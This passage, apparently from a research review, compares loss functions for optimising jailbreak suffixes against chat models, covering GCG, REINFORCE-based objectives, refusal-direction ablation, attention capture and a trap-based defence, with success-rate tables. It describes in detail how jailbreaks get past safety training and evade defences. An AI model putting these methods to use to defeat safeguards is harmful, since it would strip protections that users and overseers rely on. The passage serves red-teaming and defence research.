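Xie, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Jailbreaking as a Reward Misspecification Problem*, plotted the two quantities for suffixes aimed at Vicuna 13B. Suffixes with a high loss usually failed, but at low losses, successes and failures overlapped too much to be distinguished by loss. Success was judged by phrase matching, and errors in that method may account for some of the overlap. Still, the pattern suggests that the target-token loss is a fair guide early in a search but a poor one towards the end.

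A jailbreak can also succeed without a low loss on the target tokens. Geisler and colleagues traced a run on Llama 3 8B that optimised a different loss, and the model's most likely reply became harmful at step 17. The target phrase was still not very likely at that point, and its loss rose again afterwards.

None of this shows that activation losses are better. They are also proxies for a successful jailbreak, and some of Winninger and colleagues' suffixes lowered them without producing one. Inconsistency is a reason to prefer activation losses only if they track success more closely than the target phrase does, which experiments would have to show.

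### Gradient masking

Even a consistent loss is of little use to a gradient-based search if its gradients are uninformative. A defence masks gradients when it makes them uninformative without removing the inputs that defeat it. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) studied this problem in defences meant to stop small changes to an image from changing the label a classifier gives it.

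"Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security" identifies three ways a defence can cause gradient masking. The defence can include a step with no usable derivative, such as rounding, which makes the gradient zero or wrong. It can add randomness, so that a gradient computed on one run is a bad estimate for the next. Or it can feed the input through so many repeated computations that the gradient shrinks to almost nothing or becomes enormous.

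Seven of nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a machine-learning conference, relied on masking. Athalye and colleagues broke six of these completely and one partially. When a layer had no usable derivative, they used the real layer to compute the loss and a smooth approximation to compute the gradient. The earlier attacks had failed to find images that fooled these classifiers, even though such images existed.

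Athalye and colleagues also list signs that a defence is masking gradients. One is that attacks that don't use gradients outperform attacks that do. Another is that an attack sometimes fails even with no limit on how much it can change the image. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, warn that a defence can mask gradients without showing any of these signs.

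GCG should be less exposed to masking than the attacks in those studies, because it uses the gradient only to shortlist token swaps and then picks the best candidate by its exact loss. Geisler and colleagues tested the two stages separately on Llama 3 8B, varying whether the swaps were gradient-guided or random and which loss picked the best candidate. Random swaps did worse than gradient-guided ones under either loss, so the gradient carried some information. But random swaps with a better selection loss beat ordinary GCG by a large margin.

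The target-token loss caused that result, since the gradient helped when the loss was held fixed. The result could easily be mistaken for gradient masking because an attack without gradients beat one with them. To diagnose masking in a language model, researchers need to compare attacks that use the same loss.

### A defence that sets traps in the loss

Du and colleagues designed TrapSuffix, which a later version of their paper renames Snare, to mislead searches that use the target-token loss. They pick a set of trap tokens and fine-tune the model with LoRA on harmful requests followed by random suffixes. Each suffix S has a counterpart S′ in which trap tokens replace some of the originals. With L as the target-token loss, training has four aims besides preserving the model's ordinary abilities:

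- L(S′) should be lower than L(S) by a set margin, so that a search prefers the trap.
- L(S′) should still be high in absolute terms, so that falling into the trap doesn't produce a jailbreak.
- The gradient of L should rank a trap token ahead of every other token, which would put it at the top of GCG's shortlist.
- The model should answer S′ with something harmless that isn't a refusal, so that attacks that stop at the first reply without a refusal phrase stop too early.

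The average success rate across five attacks and three models fell from 53% to 1%, with GPT-4o as the judge. The abstract gives 0.01%, apparently because the results list the rate as 0.01. The 1% excludes jailbreaks whose suffix contains a trap token, which Du and colleagues count as defended because the defender can trace them.

The tracing results list 124 jailbreaks. If these come from the same 1,500 attempts, the defended models gave harmful answers about 8% of the time. One attack, Transfer, accounts for 91 of the 124. It succeeded in about 30% of its attempts on the defended models, compared with 69% on the undefended ones. Transfer uses a looser target than GCG, so the traps seem to work less well against an attack that doesn't require a fixed phrase.

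Du and colleagues attribute the protection to a rugged loss surface full of false minima. Two of their results suggest that this is only part of the explanation. In the first, suffixes found on the undefended models never worked on the defended ones. If the defence had only masked gradients, many of those suffixes should have kept working, so the training must also have removed some of the inputs that defeat the model. In the second, GCG's success rate stayed at zero when they left out any one or two of the four trap objectives, including the one that shapes the gradient. That test was not very sensitive, since GCG had succeeded on only 4 of its 25 requests without the defence.

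Two adaptive versions of GCG, one that avoided all the trap tokens and another that ran for up to 4,000 steps, failed on every request. But both kept the target-token loss that the defence was trained against. There is no direct reason for an activation loss to lead a search into the same traps, though these tests don't show whether it would find suffixes that work.

### What an activation loss changes in the gradient

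The chain rule of calculus makes the possible advantage precise. Let e be the input vectors, and let h be the activations at all positions after some layer. The input can affect the target-token loss L only through h, so the gradient that the search uses is

∇ₑL = Jᵀ g,

where J is the matrix of derivatives of h with respect to e, and g is the gradient of L with respect to h. The layers up to h determine J, and the layers after it determine how L responds to h, which is g. For an activation loss A, the gradient is

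∇ₑA = Jᵀ a,

where a is the gradient of A with respect to h. For the signed projection, a is just the refusal direction u. For a matching loss, it is 2(h − h_ref). An activation loss therefore keeps J and replaces g with a vector that the attacker has chosen.

A one-dimensional example shows when an activation loss helps. Suppose h = 2e, and a later layer rounds h before the model computes its output. Rounding is flat almost everywhere, so g is 0 and the output gradient is 2 × 0 = 0. An activation loss equal to h has a gradient of 2 × 1 = 2, so the search can make progress. If the rounding comes first, so that h = round(e), then J is 0 and the activation loss also has a gradient of 0 × 1 = 0.

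#### The masking must come after the chosen layer

An image defence called k-Winners-Take-All fails this condition by design. As Tramèr and colleagues describe it, the defence replaces the function that each layer applies to its output with one that keeps the k largest values and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change in the image can alter which values are kept, so the network's predictions change abruptly and its gradients are a poor guide to the effect of larger changes. A loss on activations beyond the first few layers would have much of the same problem. Tramèr and colleagues did break the defence, and the lessons they draw include trying other optimisation methods, some of which need no gradients, but not changing the objective.

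It is unclear whether TrapSuffix changes J, g or both. Its fine-tuning changes the matrices that compute queries and values in the attention blocks, and Du and colleagues mention no restriction to late layers. The objective that shapes the gradient applies at the token embeddings, so training could meet it by changing either one or both.

An attacker could target an earlier layer, before most of the masking happens, but this leaves the model more layers in which to recompute what the suffix suppressed.

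#### The chosen activations must still produce the behaviour

The target of an activation loss often comes from a model without the defence, or from an assumption about how refusal works, and a defence can make either out of date. Suppose the original model refuses whenever the first component of h is positive, so that u = (1, 0). The defence then trains the model to refuse if either component is positive. A suffix that moves a request from (3, 4) to (0, 4) reduces the squared projection onto u to zero, but the defended model still refuses because the second component is positive.

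Recomputing u on the defended model would help only partly, because no single direction captures an "either" rule. Circuit breakers change what happens to harmful activations, so they raise the same difficulty whether or not they also mask gradients.

The two conditions produce different symptoms when they fail. If the activation loss doesn't go down, there may be masking before the chosen layer, or no suffix may reach the target. If the loss goes down and the model still refuses, the target was wrong for that model.

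Athalye and colleagues' workaround for masked gradients doesn't depend on the second condition. It approximates a layer only when computing the gradient, and still computes the loss from the real output. When they used the approximation for both the gradient and the loss, their attacks became many times less effective or failed completely. A loss based only on activations leaves the layers after those activations out of both computations, so the search gets no feedback about what those layers do unless someone also checks the model's replies.

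### Feature matching on image classifiers

Activation losses have a history in image recognition, where Sabour and colleagues proposed one in 2016. Earlier attacks had mostly optimised the classifier's outputs. As *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), a review, describes the new method, the attacker starts from a source image and picks a second image with a different label. The search then makes small changes to the source until its activations at some layer resemble those of the second image. *Detection of Face Recognition Adversarial Attacks* (2019) writes the problem as

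minimise ‖φ(I) − φ(I_guide)‖² while no pixel of I differs from the source by δ or more,

where φ(I) is the activation of image I at the chosen layer and I_guide is the second image. *LOTS about Attacking Deep Features* (2016) allows any vector as the target, including one that belongs to no real image. Tramèr and colleagues later found feature matching effective against many defences that detect manipulated images.

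This is good evidence that activation losses can succeed where output losses struggle, but part of the success depends on the guide image, which has no equivalent in attacks on language models. The defended network already gives this ordinary image the label the attacker wants. If the search matches the image's activations exactly, the remaining layers must produce the same label, so the second condition holds automatically. A close match is often enough to produce that label too.

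For a jailbreak, the equivalent guide would be a prompt that already gets the defended model to answer the harmful request, and an attacker who had one would not need to search. Researchers instead use harmless prompts or a compliant copy of the model, but even matching the activations of either exactly doesn't guarantee that the defended model will answer. Images also allow finer adjustments than tokens, so a search over images can usually get closer to its target.

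Feature matching was not a universal solution for images either. Tramèr and colleagues broke all thirteen defences they examined, but they stress that no single strategy would have broken them all.

### Better losses on the output

If the fault lies in the phrase "Sure, here is", an attacker can also choose a better objective for the output. This addresses the proxy problem directly and requires no theory of where refusal happens inside the model.

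Zhou and colleagues reward the affirmative phrase and penalise refusals. They argue that refusals are easier to specify than harmful answers because refusals vary less in wording. Reversing the sign of the usual loss would let it fall without limit as a refusal became less likely, so they use −log(1 − p), where p is the probability of a refusal token. This is about 2.3 when p is 0.9 and 0.1 when p is 0.1, and it approaches zero as p does. Their loss adds this penalty for a list of refusal phrases at successive positions in the reply, so it also penalises refusals that come after an affirmative opening. This is the closest output-based counterpart to suppressing the refusal direction.

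Xie and colleagues compare a harmful reply y⁻ with the model's normal refusal y⁺, and measure both against a reference model π_ref from before safety training:

gap = log [π(y⁺ | x) / π_ref(y⁺ | x)] − log [π(y⁻ | x) / π_ref(y⁻ | x)].

Here π is the attacked model and x is the prompt. The gap is large when safety training has made the refusal much more likely and the harmful reply much less likely. An attack tries to bring the gap below zero. On Vicuna 13B, the gap separated successful suffixes from failed ones better than the target-token loss did, but it still relies on particular replies and needs a second model.

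#### Looser targets

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Guiding not Forcing*, argue that the usual loss imposes constraints unrelated to harm. It penalises a response that opens differently from the target or formats a list differently. Their method puts the target opening into the prompt, so that the model is more likely to produce it, and computes the loss only on the first few tokens of the target.

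They optimised one adversarial prompt on 20 requests, tested it on 200, and used the HarmBench classifier to judge the results. The table gives success rates averaged over three runs on the model used for the search.

| Version | Llama 3 8B | Llama 2 7B |
|---|---|---|
| GCG with minor improvements | 31.5% | 50.8% |
| Loss on the first tokens only | 25.8% | 20.7% |
| Target opening in the prompt only | 51.0% | 81.7% |
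| Both changes | 85.2% | 77.8% |

Loosening the loss did not help by itself. On Llama 2 it made the results much worse, and it added nothing once the opening was in the prompt. Most of the improvement appears to come from changing the prompt, although on Llama 3 combining both changes worked best. The Llama 3 figures are noisy, with a standard deviation of 27.6 points for the GCG baseline.

Yang and colleagues deliberately included the target in the prompt and got more harmful answers. This is somewhat at odds with Thompson and Sklar's experience on Llama 2, where prompts that contained part of the target tended to make the model produce the phrase and then refuse. One difference is that Yang and colleagues required a single prompt to work for many requests, which may have ruled out suffixes that only made the model repeat the phrase.

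#### Optimising the judge's verdict

Geisler and colleagues drop the fixed target and optimise the expected score that a judge would give the model's replies:

maximise E[R(y)], with y drawn from the model's replies to x.

R(y) is the judge's estimate, from 0 to 1, of whether reply y is harmful. The expected score can't be computed exactly, because there are too many possible replies. REINFORCE, a standard method from reinforcement learning, estimates its gradient from a few samples:

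gradient ≈ Σ (R(yᵢ) − bᵢ) ∇ log p(yᵢ | x),

where the baseline bᵢ is the average score of the other samples. If two replies score 0.9 and 0.1, their weights are +0.8 and −0.8, so the search makes the harmful reply more likely and the harmless one less likely. The target-token loss is the special case in which the only sample is the affirmative phrase and its score is always 1.

Sampling is inefficient at the start, when nearly every reply is a refusal. The method therefore includes the affirmative phrase as a seed. It also includes a random reply, the model's most likely reply and, once the search has produced one, a harmful reply. On Llama 3 8B, adding only the random reply to the seed gave no improvement. The gains came from including the harmful reply and the most likely one.

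Geisler and colleagues compared the two losses on 200 HarmBench requests, keeping the search settings largely unchanged. They ran the comparison with GCG and with projected gradient descent (PGD), which searches over mixtures of tokens and converts the result to text.

| Model | GCG, target phrase | GCG, REINFORCE | PGD, target phrase | PGD, REINFORCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 32% | 56% | 17% | 22% |
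| Llama 3 8B | 35% | 73% | 57% | 69% |
| Gemma 1.1 7B | 63% | 87% | 54% | 84% |
| Vicuna 1.5 7B | 86% | 95% | 87% | 94% |

This is stronger evidence about the loss than most attack papers provide, because the search method stays the same within each pair. However, the GCG runs used the HarmBench judge both to guide the search and to score the results, so some successes may exploit the judge's mistakes. The PGD runs used a different judge during the search and still improved on every model, though only slightly on Llama 2.

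On Llama 3 with circuit breakers, the new loss raised GCG's success rate from 2% to 23% without using hidden activations. A low success rate with the target "Sure, here is" therefore doesn't show that an attack must use activations to succeed. An activation loss that outperforms this standard target may have no advantage over a better output loss.

The gradients of output losses still pass through the model's last layers, so any masking there affects all of these losses. The REINFORCE loss also requires the model to produce an occasional harmful reply, or a seed that the search can make reasonably likely. If every reply scores close to zero, the judge's scores barely guide the search, whereas an activation loss can still measure small changes in the model's hidden activations.

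## What successful attacks do to a model's activations

The usual targets of activation losses come from interpretability research, which studies what a network computes internally. Researchers recorded the activations produced by human-written jailbreaks and by suffixes that searches had found using output-based losses. Many of these prompts lowered the refusal component, which suggested that an attack could target it directly, as Cakar and colleagues later tried.

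These recordings show a correlation between successful prompts and a low refusal component. To find out whether the component affects refusal, researchers have to change it while the model runs and see whether the replies change.

### Ablating and adding the refusal direction

Arditi and colleagues manipulated the refusal direction in 13 chat models from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3 families, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. Without any intervention, the models refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests. Ablating the direction reduced refusals and led to replies that a safety classifier labelled unsafe. Adding it at a single layer made the models refuse harmless requests. Gemma 7B, for instance, declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

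Ablating the direction had few side effects. In the largest model of each family, scores on three tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics changed by at most 1.5 percentage points. The direction is therefore a cause of refusal and fairly specific to it, although Arditi and colleagues say its meaning is unclear and it might represent something like "harm" or "danger".

They also compared the permanent version of ablation, which edits the weights, with GCG. The table gives success rates as measured by the HarmBench classifier. The system prompt is a set of instructions placed before the conversation, and Llama 2's default prompt contains explicit safety guidelines.

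| Model | Edited weights, no system prompt | Edited weights, default system prompt | GCG, default system prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 79.9% | 22.6% | 34.5% |
| Llama 2 13B | 61.0% | 6.9% | 28.0% |
| Llama 2 70B | 62.9% | 4.4% | 36.0% |
| Qwen 7B | 74.8% | 79.2% | 79.5% |
| Qwen 14B | 74.8% | 84.3% | 83.5% |

With the system prompt in place, GCG did better than the edit on all three Llama 2 models. GCG had the advantage of a separate search for each request, but suffixes that only removed the refusal component still should not have beaten an edit that removes it entirely. They probably do something else as well, such as pushing the component below zero or changing other parts of the activations. A squared-projection loss is lowest when the component is zero, so neither change would lower it further.

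### How suffixes lower the refusal component

Arditi and colleagues examined one adversarial suffix in detail on Qwen 1.8B Chat. They ran 128 harmful requests with no suffix, with the adversarial suffix, and with a random suffix of the same length. At the last token before the reply, the cosine similarity between the activation and the refusal direction was high both with no suffix and with random suffixes. With the adversarial suffix, it fell to about the level of harmless requests, a drop that adding text alone doesn't explain.

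The adversarial suffix reduced activation along the refusal direction by acting on the eight attention heads that contributed most to that direction on harmful requests. These heads normally attend to the request, but with the suffix present they attended to the suffix instead and added much less along the refusal direction. A head's attention weights add up to one, so any attention the suffix gains has to come from other tokens.

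One suffix on one small model is weak evidence, but *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (2025) found a similar pattern when comparing strong and weak suffixes on several models. The three most successful suffixes substantially lowered the activations' cosine similarity with the refusal direction, while the three least successful barely changed it. Suffixes were also more likely to transfer if they changed the activations in directions perpendicular to refusal. A suppression loss does not measure those changes, while a loss that matches an ablated copy of the original activation penalises them.

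The relationship is weaker across different types of jailbreak. *Understanding Jailbreak Success* (2024) measured how much various jailbreaks reduced a harmfulness component, and found that the size of the reduction did not clearly correspond to a jailbreak's success rate.

### Suffixes that capture attention

Ben-Tov and colleagues studied the attention effect on a much larger scale. They ran GCG on Gemma 2 2B to produce 1,200 suffixes, each optimised for a single harmful request, and tested them on 741 requests. They define a suffix's universality as the share of requests on which it works. Most suffixes worked on more than 2% of the requests, and the strongest worked on 20% to 60%.

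To find out how the suffixes work, researchers took 1,000 successful attacks and blocked selected later tokens from attending to the suffix. The attacks consistently failed when they blocked the chat-template tokens just before the reply. The researchers then wrote an affirmative opening into the reply themselves, so the suffix no longer had to produce it. For most suffixes, blocking the same tokens still made more than 60% of attacks fail. The suffixes therefore did more than produce the affirmative opening, even though GCG had optimised them only to make that opening more likely.

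The reverse experiment used 300 pairs of prompts, each containing a failed and a successful attack on the same request. Ben-Tov and colleagues copied the attention outputs at the template tokens from the successful run into the failed one, which made most of the failed attacks succeed. Together, the two experiments show that information passing from the suffix to the template tokens is a cause of the jailbreak.

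They also measured how much of the attention output comes from the suffix. Let y be the total attention output at the last template token in some layer, and let y_suffix be the part contributed by the suffix tokens. The suffix's dominance score is

D = (y_suffix · y) / ‖y‖².

For example, if the suffix contributes (4, 1) and the request contributes (0, 1), the total is (4, 2). The suffix's score is (16 + 2) / 20 = 0.9, and the request's is 0.1. The scores of all the tokens add up to one. On average, GCG suffixes scored more than 1.5 times as high as other suffixes, including handwritten instructions to comply.

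Across 350 suffixes, the correlation between dominance and universality was strongest in the later middle layers, reaching 0.55 at layer 20. The correlation held even when Ben-Tov and colleagues measured dominance only on attacks that the model refused, so high dominance is not just a result of the model complying.

In another intervention, they weakened the effect. They ranked the attention contributions from the user's text to the template tokens by attention weight, and scaled the top 1% down to a tenth of their size. On 1,500 GCG prompts, the success rate fell from 60% to 9% on Gemma 2, 16% on Qwen 2.5 and 24% on Llama 3.1. Scores on two tests of general ability fell by at most 2.2 percentage points. But GCG had optimised the suffixes against the original models, so these results don't show how well the change would work against an adaptive attack.

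This work measures how much the suffix contributes, but doesn't establish which directions that contribution strengthens. The evidence linking it to the refusal direction comes mainly from the eight attention heads that Arditi and colleagues analysed.

### Probes trained on successful and failed jailbreaks

Kirch, Weisser and colleagues tested whether all jailbreaks leave the same trace in the activations (*What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, 2025). They collected 10,800 jailbreak attempts using 35 attack methods, none tailored to a particular model, and ran them on five open models. They then trained probes on the last prompt token's activation to predict whether an attempt would succeed.

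When the training data included every attack method, the probes were more than 80% accurate on three models and at least 70% on the other two. Guessing would give 50%. When the researchers left one method out of the training data and tested the probes on it, average accuracy was typically below 70%, and many probes did worse than chance. Ministral 8B, which has no explicit safety fine-tuning, was an exception.

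Kirch and colleagues tested for causation by using the probes to alter activations in each model's middle layer while the model answered 100 plain harmful requests. With a linear probe, they added or subtracted one fixed vector. With a small neural network as the probe, they used gradient descent to adjust the activations until the probe's prediction reached a chosen value. The table shows average compliance rates across the five models.

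| Probe used | Pushed towards jailbreak success | Pushed towards failure |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21.0% | 21.0% |
| Linear | 27.8% | 15.2% |
| Small neural network | 41.0% | 4.8% |

Kirch and colleagues conclude that models represent the features behind jailbreaks non-linearly and that different attacks use different features. The interventions show that the probes found something that affects behaviour. However, the neural network's larger effect may be partly due to gradient descent, which tailors the change to each input. The researchers also acknowledge that their probes could have missed a universal feature.

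A probe's failure on unfamiliar attacks is a problem for anyone using the probe as an attack loss. The search will produce prompts unlike those in the probe's training data, and the probe may score them incorrectly.

### More than one refusal direction

Taking the difference between two averages gives one vector for each layer and position, so it can't show whether other vectors would also work. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, used gradient descent to search for others. They optimised each vector so that ablating it would make the model answer harmful requests without changing its replies to harmless ones, and adding it would make the model refuse harmless requests.

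They found whole regions of such vectors, called concept cones. A two-dimensional cone consists of every combination

r = λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂, with λ₁ and λ₂ at least zero and not both zero,

where b₁ and b₂ are perpendicular vectors of length one. Every model they tested, from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families, had cones of up to five dimensions, although some directions in the larger cones worked poorly.

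A cone could still reflect a single mechanism, because perpendicular directions can affect each other when later layers compute one component partly from another. Wollschläger and colleagues found that ablating one of two perpendicular refusal directions also weakened the other in later layers. They therefore looked for directions that are what they call representationally independent, meaning that ablating one does not change the other's cosine with the activations at any layer.

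Wollschläger and colleagues found several refusal directions. On Gemma 2 2B, ablating more of these directions together raised the attack success rate, and with four or more the rate was higher than for ablating the standard refusal direction. This suggests the directions capture different parts of refusal. But all of them were optimised on the same target replies, produced using the standard direction, so the search may have missed other mechanisms. *SOM Directions are Better than One* (2025) instead gets several directions by fitting a grid of points to the activations of harmful prompts and subtracting the average activation of harmless prompts from each point.

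#### Do the extra directions matter?

In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) argue that several different refusal directions can still act as a single control. They computed directions for 11 categories of refusal, including hate speech, missing information and requests beyond the model's abilities. The cosine similarity between directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, and some pairs were nearly perpendicular. Yet adding any of them to the model's activations increased refusals of harmful and harmless requests in much the same way. The choice of direction mainly affected the style of the refusal.

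Ablation gave a more mixed result. Removing the direction for safety refusals nearly eliminated those refusals, but the model still declined about 30% to 50% of requests in several categories unrelated to safety. The remaining refusals matter little to an attacker who only wants answers to harmful requests. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (2026), which reviews this dispute, concludes that finding several directions doesn't show that an intervention must remove more than one.

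That conclusion concerns interventions such as ablation, which remove a direction more thoroughly than a suffix does. If b₁ and b₂ span a refusal cone, a suffix can reduce a squared loss on b₁ to zero while the component along b₂ still triggers refusal.

A loss can include several perpendicular directions by adding up the squares,

L = (b₁·h)² + … + (b_N·h)²,

which is zero only if the activation has no component along any of them. The search then has more conditions to meet, and some may be unnecessary. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) provides some evidence that ordinary attacks don't suppress several directions equally. In a version of Llama 3 8B trained to have multiple refusal directions, GCG suffixes lowered the cosine with each of five directions by 10% to 15%. Two other attacks, AutoDAN and PAIR, lowered the first two by 53% to 58% and the remaining three by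 25% to 45%.

### Recognising harm and refusing

A refusal direction computed from harmful and harmless prompts may reflect both whether the request is harmful and whether the model is about to refuse. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, separated the two by studying cases where they differ, such as harmful requests that the model accepts. On Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2 7B, activations at the last token of the user's text grouped mainly by harmfulness. After the chat-template tokens, they grouped mainly by whether the model refused.

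This complicates the finding that jailbreaks look like harmless prompts at the last template token. Zhao and colleagues point out that the two may look alike there simply because the model accepts both.

Researchers computed a harmfulness direction from activations at the end of the user's text. To test it, they added a question asking the model to answer "Certainly" if the request could cause harm and "No" otherwise. With harmless requests, adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No", so the two directions have different effects. The test is weaker evidence that the refusal direction does not change the model's judgement of harm, because "No" is also a natural way to begin a refusal.

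Successful suffixes seem to affect mainly refusal. A classifier based only on Zhao and colleagues' harmfulness measure still identified 91% to 100% of successful suffix jailbreaks as harmful, depending on the model. It identified 42% to 75% of jailbreaks that rephrase the request persuasively. Persuasion appears to lower the harmfulness signal more often than suffixes do.

*From Stories to Features* (2026) reports a compatible result for GCG. At the last token before the reply, GCG suffixes moved activations towards directions labelled with concepts such as "harmful-content generation" and "secret disclosure". If those labels are accurate, the suffixes don't work by making the request appear harmless.

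Other attacks combine the two effects differently. *HARC* (2026) found that DAN, a handwritten role-play prompt, suppressed the refusal component but not the harmfulness component. PAIR pushed the harmfulness component below zero while the refusal component remained active, and CodeAttack suppressed both. These differences also depend on the layer, because the harmfulness and refusal directions merge at some layers.

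What an attack loss measures therefore depends partly on where it reads the activations. A low loss at the end of the user's text may mean that the suffix has made the request look harmless, perhaps by changing the subject, as some of Winninger and colleagues' suffixes did. A loss at the template tokens measures refusal more directly. Matching the activations of the average harmless prompt may also be more than an attack needs, since many successful suffixes leave the harmfulness signal largely intact.

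### From an observed effect to an attack loss

Even when an intervention shows that a component causes refusal, searching for prompts that give it a low value won't necessarily find more effective attacks. Ablation changes only that component of the activation at the point where it is applied, but changing a token can alter many components at once.

Studying only successful jailbreaks doesn't show how often suffixes with a low refusal component succeed. Suppose that 10 out of 1,000 suffixes are successful jailbreaks, and that all 10 have a low refusal component. If another 100 have a low component because they change the subject, only 1 in 11 suffixes with a low component is a jailbreak, so a search that selected for a low component would usually pick a failure.

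Testing a loss requires using it in a search, which Wollschläger and colleagues did with one of their independent directions. They added a term to GCG's usual loss that favoured suffixes that reduced the activations' component along that direction. The resulting suffixes greatly reduced the component and jailbroke the model 36% of the time. This shows that real tokens can influence the direction, but not that the extra term made the attack more successful, since the loss still included the target phrase.

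Ben-Tov and colleagues ran a controlled comparison for attention capture. They added the attention from the template tokens to the suffix, summed over nearly all layers, to the target-token loss. Written so that more attention gives a lower loss, it is

L = L_target − α Σ A,

where A is the attention weight from one template token to one suffix token in one head, and α sets the importance of the new term. They optimised suffixes for 10 requests, one request at a time, and repeated the experiment with three random seeds. The table gives the average universality of the suffixes.

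| Model | Target-token loss | With the attention term |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 11.2% | 20.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.1% | 9.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 35.1% | 38.6% |

The suffixes became 1.1 to 4.5 times as universal, which Ben-Tov and colleagues round to 1.1 to 5. The new term probably caused the improvement, since the search method and the amount of computation stayed the same, although the gain on Qwen is close to the margin of error. The result supports adding an internal measure to the target phrase, but the experiment didn't test replacing the phrase with that measure.

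Ben-Tov and colleagues also tried keeping the ordinary target-token loss and starting the search from handwritten jailbreaks, which already capture a good deal of attention. This mostly improved universality by a similar amount.

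## Comparisons of the two kinds of loss on ordinary safety-trained models

Researchers have compared activation losses with target-phrase losses on many chat models that have ordinary safety training and no added defence. These comparisons give a baseline for later tests on defended models. If an activation loss does better even without a defence that masks gradients or reroutes activations, its advantage on a defended model doesn't show that the defence caused it.

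A fair comparison of the two losses would use the same model, search method, starting prompt, number of steps and judge for both. A few experiments come close, but most change several of these at once.

### Replacing the loss in GCG

Cakar and colleagues ran GCG on Llama 2 7B Chat with its usual target-token loss and with five losses based on the refusal direction. They kept GCG's standard settings and ran every search for 200 steps. Each search used examples from AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful requests that Zou and colleagues released with GCG, and produced one universal suffix, meant to work on many requests. They then added each suffix to held-out requests and scored the replies with three judges.

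| Loss or intervention | Phrase matching | Llama Guard | HarmBench classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| No suffix | 39% | 0% | 0% |
| Target phrase (ordinary GCG) | 76% | 0% | 0% |
| Squared, all layers, one position | 76% | 0% | 0% |
| Squared, one layer, all positions | 81% | 3% | 1% |
| Signed, one layer, one position | 81% | 3% | 3% |
| Squared, one layer, one position | 84% | 6% | 4% |
| Squared, all layers, all positions | 91% | 9% | 1% |
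| Directional ablation, no suffix | 98% | 54% | 62% |

The broadest activation loss has a success rate 15 percentage points higher than ordinary GCG when measured by phrase matching. Cakar and colleagues conclude that activation losses need fewer steps, and that refusal may be spread across layers and positions. When measured by the HarmBench classifier, the broadest loss leads GCG by only one point and does worse than the loss that covers a single layer and position. The same loss scores highest under Llama Guard as under phrase matching, but Llama Guard's success rates for suffixes are all below 10%.

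The row with no suffix helps to explain the gap between the judges. Nothing had been added to these prompts, so most of the replies that phrase matching counted as successes were probably refusals that used none of the listed phrases. With a suffix, a reply may also lack those phrases because the model answered a different question or wrote nonsense.

To give a harmful answer, the model must also interpret the request and carry it out. The projection onto the refusal direction doesn't measure whether it can still do both. With directional ablation, which leaves the rest of the activation unchanged, the number of replies that passed the HarmBench classifier was about 63% of the number that passed phrase matching. For the suffix from the broadest loss, it was about 1%. A suffix can disrupt the rest of the activation, and these losses don't penalise that.

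It is also possible that the suffixes didn't suppress the refusal direction very well. Cakar and colleagues report success rates but not how far each search lowered the projection, so it is hard to tell a poor search from a poor target.

The experiment isolates the loss, but it is small. GCG's suffix scored zero on both classifiers, which suggests that 200 steps were too few for it, and a short run favours whichever loss falls fastest at the start. The experiment also used only one suffix per loss. When Huang and colleagues restarted GCG with ten random seeds, the number of requests on which a suffix worked varied significantly, so differences of a few points between single suffixes could easily be due to chance.

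The same paper's abstract also reports that larger models resist both activation-based and suffix-based attacks, but all the activation-loss experiments used Llama 2 7B, so they don't show how activation losses scale with model size. The tests on models of different sizes used Soft-GCG, which has an output loss. Its success rate on Google's Gemma 3 family, measured by phrase matching, fell from 58% at 1 billion parameters to 34% at 4 billion and zero at 12 billion. The rate was 100% on the smallest model, which has 270 million parameters, but that model had become incoherent.

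### Adding a refusal term to the target phrase

Huang and colleagues tested IRIS, which adds a refusal term to the target-token loss, on Llama 3 8B. They optimised a separate 20-token suffix for each of 50 AdvBench requests over 500 steps, and used Llama Guard 2 as the judge. Ordinary GCG succeeded on 2% of the requests and the full version of IRIS on 58%.

IRIS also changes the target text, but the paper includes some intermediate results:

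| Version | Success on Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|
| Target phrase only (ordinary GCG) | 2% |
| Refusal term added, equal weights (β = 0.5) | 50% |
| Refusal term given more weight (β = 0.75) | 56% |
| Target replaced with the reply under ablation | 58% |

Most of the improvement came when the refusal term was added, apparently with the same search method and target phrase as GCG. Each request is worth two percentage points, so the later changes gained only a few requests. Those gains may be due to chance, but the jump from 1 request to 25 is too large for that.

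These results don't show whether the refusal term could replace the target phrase. Huang and colleagues report no success rate for the refusal term alone, or for the new target text without the refusal term. Cakar and colleagues' results suggest that the refusal term works poorly by itself, though they tested it on a different model, with fewer steps and one suffix for all requests.

#### A weak baseline

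The size of the improvement also depends on how well GCG should have done. Mura and colleagues obtained almost the same rate for GCG on Llama 3 8B, 1.9%, but Geisler and colleagues reported 35%. Both studies used the HarmBench classifier, so the judge can't explain the difference. On Llama 2 7B, GCG's success rate was between 32% and 34% in all three studies. GCG on Llama 3 therefore seems unusually sensitive to details of the set-up, such as the requests, the exact target text or the chat formatting. Huang and colleagues found that another attack, AutoDAN, was also sensitive to the set-up, with its success rate rising from 0% to 32% when they left out the system prompts.

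So the refusal term greatly improved a search that had almost always failed, and it might add less to one that already succeeds a third of the time. Geisler and colleagues raised their success rate from 35% to 73% with an output loss based on a judge's verdict, but the two studies differ too much to rank the methods.

Huang and colleagues checked that their loss had the intended effect inside the model. In the later layers of Llama 3, activations for harmful requests with a successful IRIS suffix had a cosine similarity to the refusal direction close to that for harmless requests.

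### Transfer to other models

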